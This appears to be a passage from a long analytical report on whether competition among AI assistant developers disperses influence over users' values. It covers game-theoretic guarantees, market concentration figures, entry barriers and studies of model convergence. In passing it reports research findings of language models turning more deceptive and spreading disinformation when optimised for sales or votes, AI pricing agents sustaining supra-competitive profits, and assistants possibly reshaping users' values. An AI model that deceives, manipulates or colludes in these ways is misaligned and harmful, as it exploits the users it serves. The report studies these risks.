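By contrast, the number of developers on each side doesn't matter. If nine developers had Ward's values and only one had Hearth's, the condition would still hold exactly, with half the weight on Hearth. Hearth wouldn't need any users either, since the possibility that it could win Alice over constrains the others. The condition is therefore easy to satisfy, but the guarantee is fragile. If one of the nine bought Hearth and changed its values, *ε* would jump from zero to 0.2, although nine developers remained. The theorem also assumes that all the assistants have the same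 information, so a dissenting company with a much weaker model would offer less protection.

The developers' biases also have to cancel in a way that leaves something like Alice's own goal. This can't happen if the developers care nothing for her interests. Suppose one developer wanted her to choose family care and another wanted her to choose professional care, both regardless of the facts. No weighted average of their goals would depend on how the illness progressed, so none could match hers.

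Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, analysed a contest between two such partisans. Both send truthful updates about a fact that changes between 0 and 1. One wants the user to believe it is 1, the other wants the user to believe it is 0, and each has a limited budget of updates. They persuade through timing, reporting welcome news promptly and unwelcome news rarely. The user follows the updates only if they include enough reports of 0, and otherwise assumes 0. A few reports from the partisan of 0 therefore help its opponent, who can then send fewer reports of 0 and more of 1. So the partisan of 0 does best either by staying silent or by using its whole budget, depending on the size of the two budgets. The user benefits from the rivalry only when the partisan of 0 uses its whole budget.

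### Biases that come from error

Some developers may want to serve users and fail because training is imprecise. Collina and colleagues show that the market alignment condition can hold here too. Suppose each developer's goals equal Alice's plus random errors, which average zero and are independent of other developers' errors. With enough developers, the errors cancel. If there are |*A*| actions and |*Y*| states, then the condition holds with error *ε*, except with probability *δ*, as long as the number of developers exceeds:

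[ln(2|*A*||*Y*|) − ln *δ*] / 2*ε*²

With ten actions, ten states, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 415 developers. That number is sufficient, but fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights. Only a handful of companies train leading models, so users can't count on averaging to remove random errors. Two companies with exactly opposite interests would protect Alice better than five well-meaning ones that made independent mistakes.

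The mistakes may not be independent, since developers that train on similar text by similar methods may make similar errors. Developers also share some interests. All of them gain if people rely more on AI or oppose costly regulation of it, so no rival has the opposite interest. On such questions, every developer is likely to resemble Ward.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of models match a user's values better than single models do. One test used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated how right or wrong each action was when prompted to judge like an everyday person who relies on intuition. These ratings represented the user's values. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 rephrasings of that prompt, each representing an imperfect assistant. The best weighted combination had a mean squared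 error about 52% lower than the best single assistant's.

A similar test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, used the average ratings of real viewers as the user's values. The best weighted combination of assistants reduced the error by about 71% when the weights had to sum to one and by about 75% when they didn't. A simple average did worse than the best single assistant. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

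These tests were easy because rephrasing one prompt produced scattered variations around it, not the systematic biases of different companies. Collina and colleagues therefore repeated both tests with assistants that had distinct personalities. These included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate for ETHICS, and fans of different genres for MovieLens. The combinations again beat the best single assistant.

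The third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of several surveys on subjects such as gender, race and climate. The best weighted combination of models consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible but don't show that it holds in the actual market. The reductions in error are relative to the best single assistant, so a large reduction can still leave a large error. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states. Most importantly, the theorem is about what developers want users to do, but the tests measured what models say. A company's model might give moderate survey answers even if the company had a strong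 interest in how its users voted.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game itself, using small tables of values with five or six developers. At first, each simulated developer used the rule that would suit it best as a monopolist, and Alice chose among them. The developers she had rejected then took turns making offers that were better both for her and for themselves, until none could make another such offer. Alice never got less than the theorem guarantees. In some cases she got exactly that amount, so the bound can't be tightened in general, but she usually did better. In most cases, going from one developer to two brought a significant gain. Collina and colleagues add in the abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

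### Many users with different values

Alice is a single person, or a population that agrees about everything. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the model to many users who want different things. They compared two kinds of developers, those that can give each user a different conversation rule (as with an assistant that remembers its user) and those that must use one public rule for everyone (as with a model that anyone can download).

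The extension needs a version of the market alignment condition for each user. Each developer's payoff must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's goals must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern them. With personalised assistants, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they could with a perfectly aligned assistant that has only the information the relevant developers share. The earlier proof still works because a developer can make one user a better offer without changing what it tells anyone else.

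With a single public rule, the guarantee can fail completely. An election illustrates the paper's abstract counterexample. Suppose two developers favour rival parties, and each party has one supporter. Neither supporter knows which of 100 places is the polling station. Finding the right one is worth 1 to a supporter, staying at home is worth 0.02, and guessing is worth 0.01 on average. Each developer gains 1/3 if its own party's supporter votes and 2/3 if the other party's supporter stays at home. If neither assistant gives the location, both supporters stay at home and each developer gets 2/3. If either assistant gave it publicly, both supporters would vote and each developer would get only 1/3. Neither assistant therefore gives the location, and each supporter gets 0.02 instead of 1.

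With personalised assistants, the developers no longer stay silent. Each developer can tell its own party's supporter and nobody else, which raises its payoff from 2/3 to 1 if the other stays silent. When both do this, both supporters vote and each developer gets 1/3. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which firms that can set a different price for each customer compete away their profits.

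A public rule can still work under the stronger condition that each developer's goals are close to a weighted combination of the users' goals, with no negative weights. This condition rules out a developer that wants some users to stay at home. If the assistants can also reveal all their information, each user *i* is guaranteed the benchmark minus 2*ε*/*λ*ᵢ, where *λ*ᵢ is the largest weight that any developer gives to that user.

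The researchers used OpinionQA again, with demographic groups as the users, and found errors about 40% larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one, though the comparison is rough because the two calculations predict different things. The weights matter more than this gap. When only one model was available, 1/*λ*ᵢ for the worst-covered political group was about 7 with the best model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even a factor of 7 would turn an error of 0.08 into a permitted loss of more than 1, which is the whole scale. Adding one or two models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

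The models' combined answers also matched some groups less well than others, and among political groups they matched very conservative Americans worst. An average result could therefore hide a weak guarantee for people whose views the available models seldom express.

With personalised assistants, existing users keep their guarantee when somebody new joins, whatever the newcomer wants, but with a public rule they may lose it. In the paper's example, an honest developer gains a second user whom it would prefer to keep uninformed, so it stops revealing the facts, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

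Personalisation therefore does better here than people who worry about a "filter bubble of one" would expect. However, users in the model care only about what they end up doing. The model leaves out the pleasure of hearing that they are right, which causes that worry.

### What the guarantee assumes about developers

The theorem describes developers that have settled into an equilibrium, but finding one may be very hard. According to Yachbes and Tardos, Hossain and colleagues showed in 2024 that computing even one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) finds that in a related market, when users pick their favourite model, there may be no equilibrium in which each developer sticks to a single strategy.

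Opposed biases don't help a user if developers don't respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who must decide whether to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one is worth 1. A prosecutor always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, and their goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each chooses what to reveal as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty cases as innocent. Even after combining their evidence, the judge averages 5/3, the same as with no evidence, whereas a fully informed judge would get 2. Real developers watch one another's prices and benchmark scores closely, but it is less clear that they adjust how their assistants handle moral questions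 in response to what rivals' assistants say.

Developers might also learn to avoid competing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which AI models set prices for rival sellers. When Claude ran all the sellers, they earned substantially more than the competitive profit in all 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for Gemini, 10 for DeepSeek models and 6 for GPT models. These results are about prices, but two developers that both profited from slanted advice could in principle avoid competing to offer less slanted advice.

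Collina and colleagues also assume that developers are bound by their conversation rules. They defend this assumption because training a model is expensive and its weights then stay fixed. But a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers usually can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify, and that an older theory called cheap talk fits them better. In that theory, even a small bias destroys much of the information. Suppose the right answer lies between 0 and 1 and the adviser wants the user's answer to be 0.01 too high. The adviser can then credibly convey only which of seven ranges contains the right answer. If the adviser wants it 0.12 too high, there are only two ranges.

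Real developers want users and revenue as well as influence, which would strengthen their incentive to serve users if users could judge assistants perfectly. But *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) shows that the outcome is less certain when platforms learn from their users' data. In its model of two competing platforms, the quality users get can be anywhere between the best a platform could achieve with one user's data and the best it could achieve with everyone's. Users may stay on a mediocre platform because the alternative has too little data to be any better.

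### What it assumes about users

The proof assumes that Alice can switch for free. If she faces a switching cost of *s*, a rival must offer an improvement of more than *s* to win her over, and the same proof then guarantees only *V* minus the larger of *s* and 2*ε*. In the example of her father's care, honest advice is worth 0.05 more to her than no advice, so a switching cost of 0.05 could cancel her entire gain from competition. Value influence doesn't violate this assumption, but it makes small switching costs more important, because the harm in any one conversation may also be small.

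Value influence directly threatens the assumption that Alice can evaluate each assistant. The assumption requires her to know how well she would do with each one, on average, over all the questions she might ask. She could test the assistants on programming or arithmetic, but she decides about a parent's care only once and never learns how the other choice would have turned out. If an assistant has also changed how she thinks about family duty, she will evaluate it by standards that it helped to set.

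Competition may reward deception when audiences can't check what they hear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. All of this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Alice would have detected the deception because she knows every assistant's conversation rule. The simulated audiences instead responded to whatever appealed to them, which is probably closer to how people choose an assistant.

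The most serious problem is that Alice's goals are fixed and she knows them. Conversation can change what she believes about her father's illness but not how much she values family care. Real people often ask for advice because they are unsure what matters most. One could treat the right answer to a moral question as another unknown fact about the world, but Alice would then need to know how reliable each assistant was on moral questions, and she could not learn this from later events.

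If an assistant can change Alice's values, the guarantee no longer protects the values she started with. Suppose that after a year with Ward's assistant, she shares Ward's values completely. She now chooses professional care however the illness progresses, and Ward averages 0.75, more than it could get by giving her either honest or slanted advice. By her new values, Alice also gets 0.75, the most she can get, and *ε* is zero because Ward's goals match hers exactly. Hearth can't win her back by telling her the truth about the illness, since the truth would no longer change her choice. By her original values, she gets 0.55, less than the 0.65 she would have had without any assistant.

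No experiment has shown an assistant changing anyone's values this much. If Ward's assistant had persuaded Alice with good reasons, her new values might be the right ones to judge by. But the theorem can't distinguish good persuasion from manipulation, because it takes her values as given. It supports the competition argument for advice about facts, when developers' biases are opposed and users can judge the results, but it offers no guarantee about influence on values.

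## How concentrated the market for assistants is

In the example of Alice and her father's care, Hearth could keep Ward honest even with no users, because Alice might switch to it. That protection depends on contestability, which is how easily a new or smaller firm can take users from the leading ones. Concentration is how much of the market a few firms hold at a given time. A market can be both very concentrated and very contestable, for example if one assistant has 90% of a town's users, but they can switch to an equally good rival with one tap and move to whichever is better that month. A market split equally among ten firms has low concentration, but it also has low contestability if all the customers have signed ten-year contracts.

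Concentration is mainly relevant to the claim that influence is dispersed, because a developer influences the people who use its assistant now. Contestability is more relevant to the claim that the fear of losing users restrains developers.

### Measuring concentration by users

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Ashby's four assistants, each with a 25% share, score 4 × 25², or 2,500.

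The most widely quoted shares come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates the use of apps and websites. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of users below half for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), while Gemini had 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%. Tech Digest adds that Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI and the other assistants each had less than 5%. The three leaders contribute:

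46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The other assistants share the remaining 15.6%. They add almost nothing to the HHI if they are many and tiny, and at most about 75 points if three of them each hold just under 5%. The HHI is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100, roughly the same as in a market with three equal firms and a small fourth.

American competition agencies treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, which the National Law Review summarises, they presume a merger illegal if it significantly increases concentration and leaves the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. Both agencies have chosen to keep these Biden-era guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder Price. By Sensor Tower's figures, a merger between the makers of Gemini and Claude would add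 about 570 points to an index already far above 1,800. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a developer that reaches 46% by attracting users does not trigger it.

### Why estimates of ChatGPT's share range from 46% to 81%

The marketing firm Graphite's estimates differ greatly from Similarweb's traffic data. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, or more than 81%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). No rival reached 10%. These shares imply an HHI of roughly 6,600 to 6,800, more than twice the figure based on users.

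Timing may explain a little of the gap, since ChatGPT's sessions were flat for a year and began to rise again in July. The main reason is probably that a count of users treats someone who opens ChatGPT once a month the same as someone who opens it twenty times a day. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, gives Sensor Tower's estimates of how many minutes the average user spends with each assistant. Multiplying these by the number of users gives a rough division of time among the three leaders:

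| Assistant | Monthly users | Share of the three's users | Minutes per user per month | Share of the three's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 55% | 215 | 71% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 33% | 100 | 20% |
| Claude | 245 million | 12% | 120 | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the minutes apply to everyone in the user counts, which cover both apps and the web. If the minutes cover only app users, the true split could be somewhat different. Even so, heavier use of ChatGPT seems to explain a good part of the difference between Sensor Tower's figures and Graphite's.

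Sensor Tower's figures for time spent also show high concentration, but with a different third firm. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. DeepSeek ranked above Claude in time spent, though it has less than 5% of users by the May figures. One likely reason is that much of Claude's growth came on the web, which these figures exclude.

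### People who use several assistants

User shares also depend on how the count treats people who use more than one assistant. Sensor Tower counts a person once per assistant, even if they use it on both a phone and a computer, but someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude appears to count once for each. Dividing each leading assistant's users by its share gives the same total of about 2.4 billion. Three firms can be said to hold 84% of the market only if that total adds together every assistant's users, including the repeats. If it counted each person only once, the shares of all the assistants could add up to more than 100%.

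Adding up the users of each assistant counts people who use more than one repeatedly, which makes the leading assistant's reach look smaller than it is. Suppose ten people all use ChatGPT and five of them also use Gemini. ChatGPT has ten of the fifteen users counted, or 67%, even though all ten people use it. In the real market, the number of different people is between 1.1 billion, if every assistant user also used ChatGPT, and 2.4 billion, if nobody used two. ChatGPT therefore reaches at least 46% of assistant users. If 600 million of the 2.4 billion were repeat counts, it would reach 61%.

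There is little evidence on how much the user bases of different assistants overlap. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude on their phones. The overlap with Gemini is probably larger, because Gemini has more users than Claude and comes installed on many Android phones.

### What the counts leave out

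The "global" user shares seem to miss much of China. Sensor Tower's figures put ByteDance's Doubao under 5% of 2.4 billion monthly users, or below about 120 million, but Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 150 million weekly users.

Companies' own figures can also be much higher than outside estimates. Google claimed more than 900 million monthly Gemini users in May 2026, whereas Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. This difference hardly affects the HHI, because using Google's figure raises Gemini's share to about 34% and lowers ChatGPT's to about 42%, and the two changes nearly cancel out. The HHI depends far more on whether shares are measured by users or by sessions.

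Some people use AI without opening an assistant. Google shows AI summaries above its search results in many countries, Microsoft has put Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, which has three billion users. The six chatbots Graphite compared do not include Copilot or Meta AI. ChatGPT's share of everything people ask AI is therefore probably lower than 81%.

### Which measure comes closest to influence

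A slanted assistant gained as many votes in the town of Ashby as in Barton, despite reaching four times as many people in Barton, because it supplied a quarter of all the advice in each town. If an assistant's effect on a person is proportional to its share of the advice they take, a developer's total influence depends on its share of all consultations. Its share of sessions is a closer measure of that than its share of users. The effect of one conversation also mostly fades, so an occasional user may retain little, while a daily user keeps being influenced.

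Sessions are still a crude measure of influence over values, because five minutes discussing whether to leave a marriage may affect a user's values more than a long afternoon of debugging. The ideal measure would be each assistant's share of conversations about moral, political and personal questions, which could differ greatly from its share of sessions. An assistant popular with programmers would have a smaller share by this measure, and one popular with teenagers might have a larger share.

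Concentration would ideally also be measured by country, since people vote and argue within countries. Ten developers could split the world market evenly while each held a monopoly in a different country. Claude had nearly 14% of American users in May, compared with 10% worldwide, and Doubao may matter more in China than ChatGPT does.

The available evidence makes the dispersal claim look weaker than the headline about ChatGPT losing its majority suggests. Measured by users, the market resembles one with three or four firms, but a single company probably handles most of the conversations in the markets these estimates cover.

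### Entry is easier than expansion

Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) is an opinion on the sector by France's competition authority. Its most quoted finding is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. This does not independently confirm the shares above, because the opinion attributes the figure to Sensor Tower, citing an article on the French news site 01net, and the shares above (46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%) add up to 84.4%.

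The Autorité concludes in its opinion that the barriers to entering the assistant market are lower than the barriers to training models. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, large amounts of good data and rare expertise, but a company can launch an assistant without training one. It can pay to use another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send questions to the model and receive answers. It can also run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models from various developers, and Google's offers more than 200.

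Growing large is harder, mainly because reaching users is difficult. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, and Microsoft can put Copilot in front of people who already use its office software. One company told the Autorité that access to such channels is often the main obstacle, not the capability of the model. An assistant with many users also collects more data on what they ask and whether the answers satisfy them, which helps its developer improve it. Costs also rise with use, because every answer takes computing power, and the total can far exceed the cost of training. The difficulty of switching assistants is a further barrier.

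Much of this evidence comes from about 40 organisations that responded to a public consultation, many of them with a commercial stake in the outcome. A company without a phone operating system has good reason to emphasise the power of those that have one. But regulators have already had to deal with one such case, when the European Commission ordered interim measures against Meta in June 2026 to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants.

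The Autorité also gives reasons to think the market leaders are vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic both became major suppliers without owning an operating system or a messaging service. Assistants also seem to lack the direct network effects of social media, since a person can find ChatGPT useful even if none of their friends use it. Many people use more than one assistant, so a newcomer can attract some of their questions without persuading them to give up the assistants they already use.

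Market shares have also moved quickly. By Google's count, Gemini grew from 400 million monthly users to over 900 million in the year to May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported 750 million in February, up from 650 million a quarter earlier. Claude's American share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May, according to Huang.

These cases show that ChatGPT could lose its lead, but they are weaker evidence that a small newcomer could succeed. Google, which makes Gemini, is one of the world's largest companies and already ran the leading search engine. Anthropic trains its own frontier models, which few companies can afford to do. The French company Mistral also trains its own models and has had a public assistant since 2024, yet respondents to the consultation said that it could not match the American companies' investment or reach. A community that wanted an assistant with a distinctive outlook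 could launch one fairly cheaply, but might struggle to get many people to use it.

### Rivalry among model developers

The strongest evidence that new competitors can enter the market comes from the companies that train the models behind assistants. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

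The brief also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at any given price. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight over about three years. A model typically stayed there for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaced it. The eight developers include established technology companies and newer AI specialists, from the United States and China.

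The increase from two developers near the frontier to eight matters for the claim that competition disciplines developers, because it means more potential rivals. However, a developer can be on this frontier because its model is the best at a low price, even if more expensive models are much better, so not all eight necessarily make top models.

These are also the prices that software companies pay for API access, which is charged per token (a small piece of text). Most people use assistants for free or pay a flat subscription, so cheaper tokens do not directly give them a reason to switch. The OECD adds that agents use far more tokens per task, so the total cost of using AI may rise while the price per token falls.

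The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. Nvidia made about 90% of the specialised processors known as GPUs in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Developers that own data centres, or have special arrangements with those who do, may gain a lead that others cannot close. Search engines and social media also started out as competitive markets and became concentrated. The brief has stronger evidence that leadership in models has changed often than it has for any prediction.

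### Open-weight models as an alternative

Open-weight models offer the best chance of preventing such a lead from becoming permanent. The OECD credits open development with lowering the cost of entry, pushing down prices and reducing dependence on a few suppliers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model, and the developer can't withdraw or alter that copy.

The best open-weight models have at times come close to the leading closed models. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, came close to the performance of the best reasoning models of the time, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. But closed models may be further ahead than public comparisons show, because developers sometimes restrict access to their strongest models. Anthropic, for instance,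 has limited some of its models to a small group of companies and organisations.

A model that was among the best last year can probably still give good advice about a parent's care or a referendum. But people tend to use one assistant for many purposes, and may choose the strongest one for work and then ask it about everything else. Few people will run a large open model at home, so most would depend on a company to host it, and that company would have as much trouble reaching users as any other newcomer. The Autorité also doubts that open models will always be good enough to keep the products built on them competitive.

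Open-weight models therefore make it hard for anyone to monopolise the technology, but do less to spread users among suppliers. They would help competition most if users became dissatisfied with all the leading assistants at once, since a rival could then offer a good substitute without spending years on training. These effects depend on developers continuing to publish such models.

### Many products, fewer suppliers

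New assistants are easy to launch, but many run on the same few models, so counting assistants overstates the number of independent suppliers. Perplexity combines its own web search with models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's shopping assistant uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own models. Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini models for its new version of Siri. Someone who compares an answer from Siri with one from Gemini may think they have two independent answers when both come from Google's models.

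Market shares by product can therefore understate concentration. Suppose an assistant with 4% of users runs entirely on OpenAI's models. Counting those users as OpenAI's raises the HHI by 2 × 46.4 × 4, or about 370 points. The true adjustment is hard to calculate, because some products send different questions to different models, and the split is often unpublished.

An assistant built on another company's model counts as independent only to the extent that its seller shapes its values. The model's developer does the original training and most of the post-training. The seller writes its own system prompt, chooses the sources the assistant searches and may train the model further. It can make the assistant more cautious, more religious or more partisan, within limits that the developer sets. The two companies are therefore separate suppliers only of the values that the seller deliberately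 changes. The developer alone supplies the values that the seller never thinks about, which may be most of them.

Product companies that access a model through an API are the most dependent on its supplier. The Autorité notes that the supplier controls updates and prices, and that its terms may forbid customers from using the model's output to develop a rival. An update could change how dozens of products answer a moral question without any decision by the companies that sell them. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version, and one that uses several models can move its users from one to another.

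Developers may also be less independent of one another than they appear. The Autorité urges regulators to watch large technology companies' stakes in rival makers of assistants and their partnerships with them. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have their own assistants. A developer has reason to be careful about offending a company that supplies its computing power or brings it customers, though these ties aren't evidence that the companies coordinate their assistants' values.

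Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, where a government can affect several of them at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block everyone except American nationals from using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A similar order covering every American developer would cut off a country like France from most of the leading assistants on the same day, even if its people had spread their use evenly among them.

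## How far rival assistants differ in values, and why they converge

Spreading users among several independent developers disperses influence over values only if the developers' assistants differ in their values. If Ashby's four assistants gave the same answer to every moral question, the town's residents would hear one outlook, much as if a single company supplied them all.

Researchers have compared rival models' wording, opinions and value priorities. Wording includes the phrases, images and examples a model uses. Opinions are the positions it takes on questions such as whether Sweden should adopt the euro. Value priorities are what it puts first when two good things, such as honesty and kindness, conflict.

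Assistants can be alike in their phrasing, their opinions or their underlying values without being alike in all three. Two assistants might both tell Alice that caring for a parent is "a deeply personal decision" and then recommend opposite things. Or both might recommend family care, one because children owe it to their parents and the other because it is cheaper. Their recommendations would then differ if professional care became the cheaper option. Similar phrasing is therefore weak evidence about whether users can find a different outlook by switching.

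Most available studies also tested models directly, without the system prompts that companies add in their apps, so the apps may be more or less alike than the models.

### Wording

The best-known evidence of similar wording comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and reported on 25 models in detail. To compare answers, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A pair of texts scores close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

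Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models used the same phrases. When asked to advertise an iPhone case, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format even when their ideas differ. They therefore examined pairs of the original answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence.

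Some of the effect remained, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. However, those pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so they are better evidence that an assistant repeats itself than that rivals resemble one another. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the typical score for different ideas (0.70 to 0.72).

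Schaeffer and colleagues also found that about 80% of answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and the original study collected no human answers, so there is no baseline for judging whether the models are unusually uniform.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 requests in 13 languages, and about three volunteers had answered each request. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore recovered slightly more than half of the variety lost by asking one model repeatedly instead of several people.

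The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain the repetition within a model, but they did not report checking whether it explained the similarity between models. They also tested none of the leading closed models, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In Basque, the human answers were more alike than the answers from different models.

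In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including recent ones from all the leading developers, to name one example from each of 96 categories. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older American survey. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison. But virtues were among the categories where the models agreed least, and the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23% of answers.

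These studies show that models often choose the same words and examples. That may make culture duller, but hearing "oak" from every assistant doesn't push a person towards any moral or political view.

### Opinions

The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues is more relevant to values. The researchers combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs. They wrote three versions of each prompt, one neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition. The six models produced 148,302 responses. The researchers scored the responses to the neutral prompts from −2 (complete opposition to the proposition) to +2 (complete support).

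The table compares each model's positions with those of the other five, using correlation and average difference. A correlation of 1 means that two models' scores rose and fell together perfectly across the propositions, and 0 means that they were unrelated. The average difference is in points on the scoring scale.

| Model | Average correlation with the others | Average difference from the others | Propositions with mostly neutral answers |
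|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.823 | 0.236 | 43 |
| Claude | 0.822 | 0.238 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 0.807 | 0.257 | 11 |
| Mistral | 0.786 | 0.256 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | 0.773 | 0.426 | 77 |
| Grok | 0.627 | 0.354 | 9 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT's model stood out mainly for how often it was neutral. Grok differed most in which propositions it supported, particularly on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2, while the other five averaged almost exactly zero. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.5 and the others averaged +0.8.

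These scores partly reflect a willingness to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. The other five models also averaged +0.8 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which is politically opposite to a third legal gender. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 propositions. An AI model did the scoring, and human coders have not yet completed their planned check. The differences between models are therefore more informative than any model's apparent position.

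All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was closer to one party than another by a statistically significant margin. In a similar American test they cite, every model leaned towards the Democrats.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) also found political clustering, using a different method. The researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, including 150 American policy proposals, and calculated how strongly each model favoured each outcome. They compared these preferences with those of American politicians, as simulated by another AI model. Most of the models were close together, on the left of the main political divide.

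All six models in the Swedish study usually argued for whichever side a prompt requested, so users can get a different opinion by asking for one. But assistants can also influence users through their default answers, the ones they give when nobody specifies a side. Much of the variety in those answers came from Grok. If xAI made Grok resemble its rivals, users would lose much of their current choice on migration, crime and gender, just as Alice would lose her protection if Hearth's values changed.

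### Value priorities

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied priorities in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* using requests that force a choice between two good things. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values observed in real conversations with Claude and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, without any moral lesson.

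Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to more than 300,000 such requests. An AI model then rated how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000.

Models from the same company tended to have similar priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. In one case, when a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models declined, while other models treated the request as harmless. Users might care about such differences when choosing an assistant.

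The researchers measured these priorities only on requests they had selected because the models disagreed. Their results therefore show that rival models can differ a great deal, but not how often the difference would matter in ordinary use. The tested models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, are also more than a year old. Models from the same company differed too. OpenAI's five models, which share a behaviour document, disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests. Users may therefore get different values when a company updates its model, even without switching to a rival.

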